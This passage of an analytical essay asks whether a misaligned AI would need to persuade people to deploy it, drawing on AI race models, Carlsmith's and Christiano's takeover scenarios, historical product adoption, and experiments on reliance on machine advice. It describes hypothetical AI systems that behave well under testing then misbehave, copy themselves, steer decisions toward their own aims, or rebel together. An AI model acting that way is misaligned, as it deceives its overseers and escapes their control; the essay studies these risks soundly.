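Halving the enmity reduces the 60% to 20%. In every case the teams know exactly how much risk they are running, and the finished AI never has to convince anyone to turn it on. That makes the model relevant to the claim about persuasion. Its main limitation is that it leaves out any such step by assuming that building the AI and releasing it are the same event.

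Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk of disaster, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that can see a close rival has a reason to cut its precautions. Later work weakens this conclusion. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects, one of which is that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed and can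 respond to each other. In this model secrecy is harmful, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and so is more tempted to break an informal truce. Armstrong and colleagues' model has only one round, which leaves no room for a truce. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the situation of AI companies on this point, since they watch and respond to each other for years.

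Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two sources of danger, the desire to win and the fact that each laboratory bears only part of the hazard it creates. In the paper's scenario, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on research during the period when AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. If they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a probability of about 4%. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

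Gan describes these figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories choose to spend half their computing on research. The model therefore can't show that real laboratories will race, only how strong their desire to win would have to be if they did. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the shared hazard would justify giving up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the rest has to be due to the prize for winning. Gan also argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026, won't slow such a race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speed.

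All these models assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose in each round between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

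The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The most consistent was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. Players who were ahead also chose Unsafe less often, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113).

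These patterns come from a search that began after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated. Participants also risked only small losses of their own, while a director who releases a dangerous system puts other people at risk. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that people reliably become more cautious as the danger grows. Participants often chose Unsafe even when it could bring a 90% chance of a setback, and they appeared to pay more attention to each other than to the size of the risk.

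### When a system is too useful to leave alone

The models describe developers, but customers, governments and voters also want things from a capable system. Carlsmith uses an analogy to show how strong this demand could be. Suppose scientists create a species of chimpanzee much more intelligent than humans. They keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. The chimps can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning strategies for businesses, armies and election campaigns. But they don't care about helping people, and they would take power if that brought them more food and entertainment.

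Carlsmith thinks it would become harder and harder to keep the chimps in the laboratory. If a new pandemic broke out, there would be strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Candidates who refused their help would lose to candidates who accepted it, and companies and armies would face the same problem. As people used the chimps in more ways, the chimps would get opportunities that nobody had planned for.

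In this story everyone knows what the chimps are like, and the chimps don't have to hide their motives or persuade anyone, because people come to them. The story appeals to intuition and contains no evidence about what people would do. One could object that people do keep some things locked up. Carlsmith mentions an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone, which its makers would have strong reason never to release. But nobody has much use for such a virus, whereas the chimps can cure cancer, and a misaligned AI that people wanted to use would be like the chimps in this respect.

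Refusing to deploy AI can also become harder over time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes four incentives that could lead an economy to hand more decisions to AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that give it up. An AI system can be copied for the price of the computing it uses, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people brings taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while using AI brings few equivalents. Once people expect a job to be automated, they stop training to do it.

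The finance chief from the earlier sections would meet all four. Suppose she keeps the agent away from supplier payments this year. Her competitors let their agents make the payments and spend less on staff. Fewer young people train as accountants because they expect the work to disappear, so the people she needs become harder to find. In a few years, refusing has become more expensive, although the agent is no more trustworthy. In the decision rule, H has fallen while q has stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist such pressure to be displaced by those who don't, and they think this could leave humanity without influence even if no system ever plotted to seize power. Their argument is about incentives that would exist if AI could do most human work, and they don't measure how strong those incentives are. The speed at which businesses adopted earlier technologies is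 a partial guide to their strength.

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) describes the scenario he considers most likely to end in catastrophe, in which people deploy AI extremely widely before anything bad happens. AI systems design and run factories, warehouses and data centres, write most of the world's software, make most trades, handle complicated lawsuits, and would fight any war that broke out. Few people understand the most important parts of the economy, so people judge an AI's decisions by their results, and other AI systems do most of the monitoring.

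A misaligned system doesn't need to persuade anyone in this process, because people give it work when it gets the work done, long before its aims make a difference. Christiano stresses that such a world is not bad in itself. His optimistic futures also include a point at which AI systems acting together could take over, but people reach it only after they have good reason to believe that the systems wouldn't try. He calls his conclusions speculative, and he puts the probability of the failures he describes at tens of percent rather than considering them very likely. He also expects that if the problem is real, there is a good chance that researchers will be able to demonstrate it in a laboratory first.

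### Why competition need not lead to recklessness

Carlsmith raises the example of drug companies against his own argument. They compete fiercely and gain a great deal from being first, but they don't generally race to sell the least safe medicine. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability have together set a minimum standard of safety, and he warns that game theory differs from "the concrete mess of social and political reality".

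The worked example shows how such a floor could operate. Liability increases L, the loss that the laboratory head would bear herself. If L doubled from 50 to 100, her threshold with the rival in the picture would fall from 9% to just under 5%, and at q = 5% she would narrowly decide against deploying. A licensing rule that bound every laboratory would lower her threshold further. If it cut the chance of a rival causing the loss from 80% to 10%, her threshold would drop to about 2.2%, even if her own liability stayed the same. She would then have a good reason to wait, because waiting would prevent the harm.

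Liability and licensing may restrain AI companies less than they restrain companies in other industries. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so liability stops adding deterrence once the harm exceeds that amount, as it would in a catastrophe. A licensing body helps only if it can tell safe systems from dangerous ones, which drug regulators do through trials on patients. Carlsmith also observes that these mechanisms haven't made polluters pay enough for climate change. Even so, competition between laboratories doesn't guarantee that they will release whatever they have.

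Self-interest can sometimes produce restraint without a regulator. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and its likelihood depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of a safety standard that improves at a steady rate. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint between two firms level with the safety standard is not. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing (pausing when too far ahead of safety) can be an equilibrium. When it is high, of the two, only pacing is. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms also favour pacing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, likewise finds that when two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

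These results support a version of premise 3, in which competitors who all understand that a technology is dangerous enough will hold it back. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard, but real developers have to estimate it. A developer that thinks the hazard is low when it is high will race where a well-informed firm would stop. A misaligned system that behaves well in testing would encourage that mistake.

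### Whether one reckless deployer is enough

A 65% chance that at least one of ten actors deploys a dangerous system is alarming only if one deployment can lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith distinguishes between failures that are easy to correct and failures that are not. A laboratory that notices its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the AI down, but if an AI has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, deleting every copy might be very hard. One reckless deployer could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the system can spread and acquire resources faster than people can respond, or if it is far more capable than anything people could use against it.

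Christiano thinks that in a world full of AI systems, one that behaves badly is generally not a problem, because others would oppose it or alert people. The danger in his scenario is that many systems fail together because developers trained them in similar ways. He compares the situation to a revolt. As long as each system expects the others to obey, rebelling is a losing strategy, so they all behave well. If something such as a war weakened human control, each might conclude that the others would rebel too, and then they all could. Carlsmith's report also describes a slower route, in which many uncoordinated systems each do limited harm that adds up to a catastrophe no single deployment caused.

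For Christiano's scenario and the slower route, the relevant probability is that many actors deploy, not that at least one does. If ten actors each have a 10% chance of deploying and decide independently, the probability that five or more deploy is only 0.16%. If they always decide alike, it is 10%. Correlation makes widespread deployment much more likely, although it makes a lone reckless deployer less likely.

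If a single system could do irreversible damage, the unilateralist's curse and the number of actors are enough to make the original claim false, because somebody will probably misjudge the risk or not care about it. If catastrophe requires broad deployment, a few mavericks can't cause it, and the doubter is right that a great many people would have to go along. But rivalry, falling costs and useful results push all of them towards deployment at once, so the ten actors are no longer independent and p doesn't stay at 0.1. Whether p rises enough for broad deployment depends on how people behave when a product is attractive and its safety is in doubt, and a model can't determine that.

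## What earlier technologies show about adoption and safety

People have often had to decide whether to use attractive products before anyone knew how safe they were, and they have accepted some and rejected others. In the 1920s Americans drank radium water as a tonic, and for about three decades shoe shops X-rayed children's feet. But nuclear power met so much opposition that some countries gave it up.

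### How a new product spreads

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt something new. He treated adoption dates as a bell curve and divided it at whole standard deviations from the average date. The first 2.5% of adopters are "innovators", the next 13.5% "early adopters", the next 34% the "early majority", the next 34% the "late majority", and the last 16% "laggards". In everyday speech, "early adopters" means the first two groups together, or 16% of the total. Research in the 1950s had found that the farmers who adopted first tended to have larger farms, more money and more appetite for risk, so they could presumably afford a failed crop better than their neighbours.

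These percentages follow from where Rogers divided the adoption curve. They hold for every product, including one that hardly anybody buys, so they don't show that 2.5% of the population will try any new product. Whether a few enthusiasts can set off wider use depends on how much other people copy them.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass put copying into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Let F be the fraction of the eventual market that has already adopted the product. In each period, the fraction of the remaining people who adopt it is

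p + q × F.

Here p, the coefficient of innovation, is the rate at which people adopt regardless of how many others have. The coefficient of imitation, q, is how much that rate rises as F grows. In published applications, p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.38 when time is measured in years. With those values, adoption proceeds as follows.

| Year | Already adopted at the start (F) | Rate among the rest (p + qF) | New adopters | Adopted by the end |
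|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 5.7% | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 19.0% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 10.2% | 8.3% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 47.8% | 21.1% | 11.0% | 58.8% |

Someone who hasn't yet adopted the product is seven times as likely to adopt it in the eighth year as in the first, even though the product hasn't changed. After ten years, 78% of the market has it. Only about 22 of those 78 percentage points come from people adopting independently of others (p), and the rest come from imitation. Without imitation (q = 0), 26% of the market would have the product after ten years.

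Making people warier of going first delays this process but doesn't stop it. If p were 0.003, a tenth of the usual value, half the market would have adopted after a little over 14 years instead of a little over seven. A small group of willing early adopters can therefore be enough to start widespread adoption, and the people who follow may never look into the product's safety themselves. In *Innovation Diffusion*, Muller and Peres review this research and describe how acceptance of a product in one country makes customers in other countries see less risk in it, even if the two groups never communicate. Other people's use of a product is weak evidence that it is safe, and weaker still if the harm takes years to appear.

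In Bass's model, p includes the effect of advertising, so the first buyers, whom p represents, may still have needed convincing. They may have listened to a salesperson instead of to earlier buyers, but even then people persuaded them, not the product.

### Why some products stall

A more serious objection is that many products never get past their first users. The Bass model can't represent this, because it takes the size of the eventual market as given and assumes that everyone in it eventually adopts. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and predicted the peak of their sales well, but only products that sell reasonably well have a peak worth predicting. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of such models, but the larger number doesn't remove the problem, because few people keep long sales records for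 products that failed.

Muller and Peres point out that the model leaves out the slow period that real products often go through before sales take off, while word of mouth is still getting started. The course notes *Market Entry and Diffusion* summarise work by Van den Bulte and Joshi (2007), who divide the market into "influentials", who follow new developments, and imitators, who copy them. That division fits a dip that often appears between early and later adoption. The consultant Geoffrey Moore made a similar gap famous in 1991 as "the chasm". He argued that enthusiasts put up with faults that the early majority won't accept, and that the early majority wants to hear from people like themselves.

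Distrust could widen that gap. Some later versions of the Bass model let p be negative, which represents a product that people avoid until enough others have it. Adoption then begins only if the maker can first get the product to more than −p/q of the market, or about 5.3% when p is −0.02 and q is 0.38. Makers can reach such a threshold by cutting the price for early users or giving them the product. Muller and Peres note that this can be profitable because early users' recommendations reach more people, which makes early users worth more to a firm than later ones.

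A stall in adoption matters most to the public version of the claim, in which most ordinary people must be convinced. The willing-actor version requires only one customer. If finance chiefs stopped adopting an accounting agent once 16% of them had it, the agent would still be doing the accounting at nearly one firm in six.

Adoption can be slow for reasons other than caution. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David on electric power, whose effect on productivity took nearly 40 years to show after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. If firms take decades to give AI important work, they may be waiting for evidence that it is safe, or they may only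 be reorganizing their operations to make use of it.

### Radium water and shoe-shop X-rays

Soon after the discovery of radium, some doctors began giving patients tiny amounts of it for rheumatism, high blood pressure and other complaints. By 1914 a radium company had successfully lobbied the American Medical Association to approve a radioactive water treatment, according to Popular Science's *The radioactive ‘miracle water’ that killed its believers*. Patent medicine makers followed with radioactive pills, salves and drinks. The best known was Radithor, distilled water containing radium, which its makers advertised for more than 150 conditions, especially tiredness and impotence. *Radithor and the era of mild radium therapy* (1990) puts sales at over 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930.

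ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, a page from a museum collection on the history of radiation, describes how little reliable information buyers had. William Bailey, who made Radithor, guaranteed that it was "harmless in every respect". He called himself a doctor, claiming a degree he didn't have, and had already been to prison over a car company whose factory was an abandoned sawmill. In the same decade, women in the neighbouring town of Orange, New Jersey, who painted watch dials with radium and pointed their brushes with their lips were falling ill.

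Eben Byers, a steel company president and former amateur golf champion, began drinking Radithor in December 1927 after a physician recommended it for an injured arm. He drank an average of three bottles a day for two years, about 2,200 in all. He felt invigorated, praised it to everyone, and gave cases of it to business colleagues. In Bass's terms he was a source of imitation, and his enthusiasm was sincere. He stopped in 1930, when his teeth started falling out. In December 1931 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Bailey to stop describing Radithor as harmless, and Byers died the following year. His physician denied that radium had killed him, adding that he had drunk as much Radithor himself and was healthy at 51.

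Other customers needed even less encouragement. Time magazine described a salesman who felt run down and heard about radium tonic from a friend. He asked his doctor, who had no objection, then went to the plant, traded his guitar for four cases and drank three.

The shoe-fitting fluoroscope, an X-ray machine in a wooden cabinet, was in use for longer. Customers put their feet in a slot and saw the bones inside their shoes on a glowing screen. ORAU's *Shoe-Fitting Fluoroscope (ca. 1930-1940)* traces it to a Boston physician, Jacob Lowe, who showed it to shoe retailers in 1920. Early machines cost around $900. By the early 1950s about 10,000 were operating in the United States, 3,000 in the United Kingdom and 1,000 in Canada.

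Safety standards for shoe-fitting X-ray machines came late and did little at first. In 1946 the American Standards Association recommended a limit of 2 roentgens (a unit of X-ray exposure) to the feet in five seconds, and no more than 12 such exposures a year for a child. Surveys in the late 1940s found that over 60% of inspected machines exceeded the limit. By 1949 state health departments and medical journals were raising concerns, according to Healio (2008). Yet the machines were most popular after that, in the early 1950s, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Pennsylvania became the first state to ban them in 1957. By 1960 regulation and pressure from insurers had removed them from American shops, although some remained in Britain and Canada until at least 1970.

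Manufacturers also used the standards in their advertising. One company said its machine complied fully with them, and a radio commercial called the machine's commendation from a parents' magazine a symbol of "safety and quality". The benefit to parents was doubtful. The historians Jacalyn Duffin and Charles Hayter, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Better Feet Through Radiation*, call the fluoroscope an elaborate advertisement for shoes, and at least one survey found that salesmen also considered it a gimmick.

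Neither case strictly refutes premise 3, the claim that people withhold access until something convinces them that a product is safe. Byers had his physician's recommendation and the parents had a magazine's seal, so many users probably were convinced. But it took very little to convince them, and fluoroscope users stayed convinced after specialists had published warnings. If a recommendation or a seal is enough, premise 3 provides much less protection than it seems to. Neither product could persuade anyone, so the cases count fairly directly against premise 4, which requires the system itself to persuade people.

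### Reactors, robot cars and the 737 MAX

Nuclear power is the most familiar example of a technology that distrust held back. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each strengthened opposition. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and their last reactors closed in 1990. Germany shut its last three in April 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build power stations. They attribute this to the fact that a country that cuts corners on reactor safety mostly endangers its own people, who can object.

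Distrust wasn't the only obstacle to nuclear power. American utilities were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Still, nuclear power is good evidence that people can refuse a useful technology for decades, even under strong economic and military pressure to master the science behind it. It also shows that people's resistance to a technology may not closely match its danger. Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than reactor accidents have, yet coal met much less resistance for most of its history.

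Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison, because several companies developed the same product with different attitudes to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four of these companies.

| Company | Approach to safety | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment and voluntary transparency | Leading on safety and ahead of Cruise |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment, worse safety results | Shutting down |
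| Uber | Notoriously lax safety culture | Had sold its self-driving unit |
| Tesla | Aggressive, often accused of testing on its customers | Facing lawsuits and regulators, outcome open |

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

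Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety caused these commercial failures. The link is clear for Cruise, which couldn't carry passengers without a permit. The evidence for a general rule is weaker, because it comes from only four companies and Waymo had other advantages, including an early start and a rich parent company. Tesla doesn't fit the rule well, since it released driver-assistance software to customers early and was still selling it in 2025.

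The timing of the corrections matters more for the claim about persuasion, because Uber's and Cruise's self-driving cars were already on public roads when they hurt people. Officials had allowed them there without proof that they were safe, and removed Cruise's only after an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this approach as a light touch, in which regulators set standards and gather evidence while keeping the power to revoke a licence. That can work well for cars because one bad crash injures a few people and leaves time to recall the other cars. But the cars' record therefore can't show that gatekeepers reliably keep unsafe systems out.

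Boeing's 737 MAX followed the same sequence in an industry with much stricter regulators. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software Boeing had added to the design repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The model kept carrying passengers for more than four months after the first crash. Regulators around the world grounded it after the second, and American regulators kept it grounded until November 2020. The direct cost to Boeing was around $20 billion.

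Carlsmith's example of the 737 MAX shows how expensive failure is for a company, but it also shows that the prospect of a large loss deters a company only as far as its managers see the loss coming. Boeing already knew that crashes are expensive, and it still sold a plane with a dangerous fault. It had developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a more efficient Airbus, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its employees had misled American officials about the plane's software.

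### Why some harms stop a product and others don't

Social media kept spreading even though people have blamed the algorithms that choose what users see for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as the counterexample to self-driving cars. Competition has pushed companies further in the same direction, as when TikTok's success led rivals to rely more heavily on recommendations, and regulators have been slow. Investigators can usually establish what failed when a car hits someone, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But nobody can easily say what an app contributed to the depression of a teenager who uses it for hours a day, and researchers still disagree about the effects across whole populations.

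Setting the cases side by side suggests what matters.

| Case | When the harm appeared | Could people trace it to the product? | Who bore it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radithor | After months or years | Yes, once a famous user fell ill | Users | Sales ended by about 1931 |
| Shoe X-rays | Mostly years later, if at all | Rarely | Children and shop staff | Left US shops about ten years after the warnings |
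| Nuclear accidents | Within hours or days | Yes, though not for each later illness | Workers and neighbours | Some countries closed their reactors |
| Self-driving cars | At once | Yes | Pedestrians and other road users | Uber and Cruise left the business |
| 737 MAX | At once | Yes, within months | Passengers and crew | Grounded for 20 months |
| Social media | Gradually | Researchers disagree | Users and people around them | Use continued |

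How quickly harm appeared and how easily it could be traced explain the different outcomes in these cases better than the amount of harm. One death in Tempe seriously damaged Uber's programme, while thousands of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes gave out excessive doses for years. ORAU's history of the fluoroscope mentions no reported injuries to customers. The known victims worked with the machines, among them a saleswoman whose hands developed dermatitis after ten years of use and a shoe model who lost a leg to a radiation burn. Any cancers among customers would have appeared decades later and looked like any other cancer. Radithor falls between these two cases. Its harm was slow, but Byers was rich and well known, and his symptoms were unusual enough for investigators to connect them with radium.

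Who suffers a harm affects whether anyone has both a reason and the means to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor list older industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing factories. The harm fell on workers and customers, who found the dangers hard to judge in advance. Companies stopped competing this way when regulation made them pay for the harm. Early car makers also didn't see safety as their responsibility, and the standards that now make a robotaxi crash a scandal took most of a century to develop.

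Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An accounting agent could resemble either. If it pays a supplier twice, the finance chief sees the error on the next statement and knows the agent caused it. If it gradually steers contracts towards suppliers that suit its own aims, she sees only slightly higher costs, which could have many innocent explanations. The historical pattern suggests that she would quickly remove an agent that made duplicate payments but might keep one that steered contracts for years.

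The pattern also partly supports the doubter's view. If misaligned systems usually cause small, obvious accidents before they can cause large ones, people may react as they did to Cruise, and soon enough to prevent the large ones. The 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, led to new curbs such as circuit breakers that halt trading.

### How far the comparison can go

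These six cases are famous because of how they turned out, which makes them a poor sample. Most new products that people try without much evidence of safety turn out to be harmless, and nobody remembers those buyers as reckless. Companies also abandon dangerous products before launch, and few of those decisions become well known. The cases show that people sometimes adopt a technology before there is much evidence that it's safe, and that accidents sometimes lead people to stop using one, but not how often either happens or how likely either would be for a new technology.

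The products also differ from a misaligned AI in that they did nothing to appear safe, even though some of their makers concealed or denied dangers. This difference probably makes the history too encouraging. A bottle of Radithor gave off the same radiation in a laboratory as in Byers's house. Bailey offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that it contained less radium than the label stated, and nobody claimed the money. A buyer who understood what radium does to bone could have learned the danger from the label. A finance chief would get no such warning from an AI agent that recognized tests and behaved safely during them.

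## Experiments on how readily people rely on machine advice

The claim assumes that people are unwilling to rely on a machine until something convinces them. Psychologists long believed that people distrust machine judgment. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) traces this belief to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple formulas forecast better than clinical experts, and the experts wouldn't accept it. Researchers didn't test the belief until decades later, and the two best-known tests seem at first to contradict each other.

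### Aversion and appreciation

In the first study in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used real applicants' test scores, interview ratings and work experience to predict how each applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made its own predictions from the same data. Before the main task, some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 predictions of their own, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

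The model was the better choice in every group, but participants who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.5 among those who had only watched the model. Seeing their own mistakes didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues called this reluctance to use the model "algorithm aversion" and found the same pattern in three further studies that varied what people had seen.

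Some of these participants had started with very high expectations. In a study on ranking American states by number of airline passengers, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. The later loss of confidence was partly a correction, although people who had seen the model's forecasts still expected about 15.

Logg and colleagues measured how far people move towards advice. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The measure, called weight on advice, is

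(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

For example, someone who guesses 143 pounds, hears 163 and changes to 152 has put a weight of 0.45 on the advice. All participants were told 163 pounds, one pound off the correct answer. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, and those who thought it came from other people gave it 0.30. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and guessed whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

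The two papers differ mainly in timing. Logg and colleagues gave advice to participants who had not yet seen the algorithm make a mistake. They point out that participants in the earlier studies who hadn't seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People's choices also depended on whether the alternative to the algorithm was their own judgment or someone else's. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any past forecasts, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

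Later research suggests that the type of task matters too. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and they don't think the decision needs to be tailored to an individual. It reports a modest preference for AI when both conditions hold (d = 0.27, where d is the difference in standard deviations). MIT Sloan gives sales forecasting as an example. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), but they think it depends strongly on context, changes quickly, and often results from how researchers study it.

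These results go against premise 3, the claim that people withhold access until convinced, if the premise means that people refuse at first. The results fit better with the view that people are fairly willing to try a machine and become less willing when they see it fail. They would probably stop using an accounting agent that made serious mistakes in its first month, but would have no such reason to stop using one that closed the books cleanly for a year, whatever its aims were. Bookkeeping also seems to be the kind of impersonal task for which people prefer AI once they think it is good enough.

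### Following a language model's wrong answers

Unlike a statistical model that gives only a number, a chatbot can explain itself and answer objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with predictions and planned analyses recorded in advance. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. The experimenters told a language model which answer to argue for and controlled how often that answer was right.

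The third experiment was the hardest for the model. In the first four rounds, the model was either always right or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued for the wrong answer to the question that each participant had earlier got right with the most confidence, 95% on average. Half the 420 participants learned the correct answer after each round. Some participants had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line message naming an answer. The following shares of participants gave up their correct answer.

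| Earlier advice | Told the correct answers? | After a conversation | After a one-line message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Yes | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong | Yes | 21% | 6% |
| Always right | No | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong | No | 48% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much less on a model that had misled them. Without feedback, they followed the model about as often whether it had been right or wrong, and the differences in the lower two rows could be due to chance. An earlier experiment used questions people were unsure of and gave no feedback. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 89% of participants if it had been wrong four times and 90% if it had been right four times.

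Jones and colleagues concluded that people's trust in the model starts high and falls when they see errors. They had expected people to distrust it at first and defer to it only after it had built up a record. The conversations overstate the starting trust, because the model was arguing its case from the first round. The one-line messages are a cleaner test. In the first round, about 30% of people who disagreed with such a message switched to its answer, although the experimenters had picked questions that people felt sure about. This suggests that people trusted the model moderately before it had any track record. With feedback, the share who switched fell to 4% by the fourth round if the messages were always wrong, and stayed at about 28% if they were always right.

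The conversations give some support to premise 4, that convincing people takes substantial persuasion by the system. Jones and colleagues assume that a faulty or misaligned AI does harm only by talking people into accepting its conclusions or following its advice. Across all conditions, 42% of people gave up their correct answer after a conversation and 17% after a one-line message. Argument helps a great deal when someone already holds a firm view, but a good record made as much difference. A quarter of those who had seen four correct messages abandoned an answer they were almost certain of because a fifth message contradicted it without giving a reason. This resembles the agent that behaves well during its trial and misbehaves afterwards, and it took very little communication.

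Other experiments test how people use AI advice when they have no firm view. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people across five experiments about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and in the first experiment people without AI did so 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. When the answers had no consequences for participants, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with AI got 9.2% right. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI scored 76 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 for people without it.

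Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this deference can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had no way of knowing that, and many had presumably got good answers from other chatbots, so deferring to the model may have been reasonable. Whether they were careless or reasonable hardly matters for the claim about persuasion, because the model gave short answers and didn't argue for them. In most of the experiments people had to click to see the answers, and in one of these they did so for more than five questions out of six.

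### Warnings, money and expertise

Jones and colleagues told participants in their conversations that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Participants still made many errors, but without an unwarned group for comparison, we can't tell how much the warning helped.

Paying people for accuracy reduced their reliance on AI a little. In one of the film experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people with nothing at stake, and their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%. They declined to answer 8% of the time rather than 2%, but people with the same stakes and no AI declined 41% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on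 willingness to decline, but found no evidence of this in any of three experiments. They infer that people can still use their own judgment around AI when they have a reason to, but leave open whether larger stakes would close the gap.

Professional experience seems to reduce reliance on advice. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation and forecasting tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 people who worked in American national security. The professionals discounted advice heavily, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because they had ignored mostly good advice. The same stubbornness would have protected them from bad advice. This is evidence for the gatekeeper version of the claim, since gatekeepers are often experts. But experts who ignore good and bad advice alike aren't judging whether a system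 is safe. If a firm's finance chief behaves this way, the firm may come under pressure to replace her judgment once the agent's record is better than hers.

### Relying on a system without trusting it

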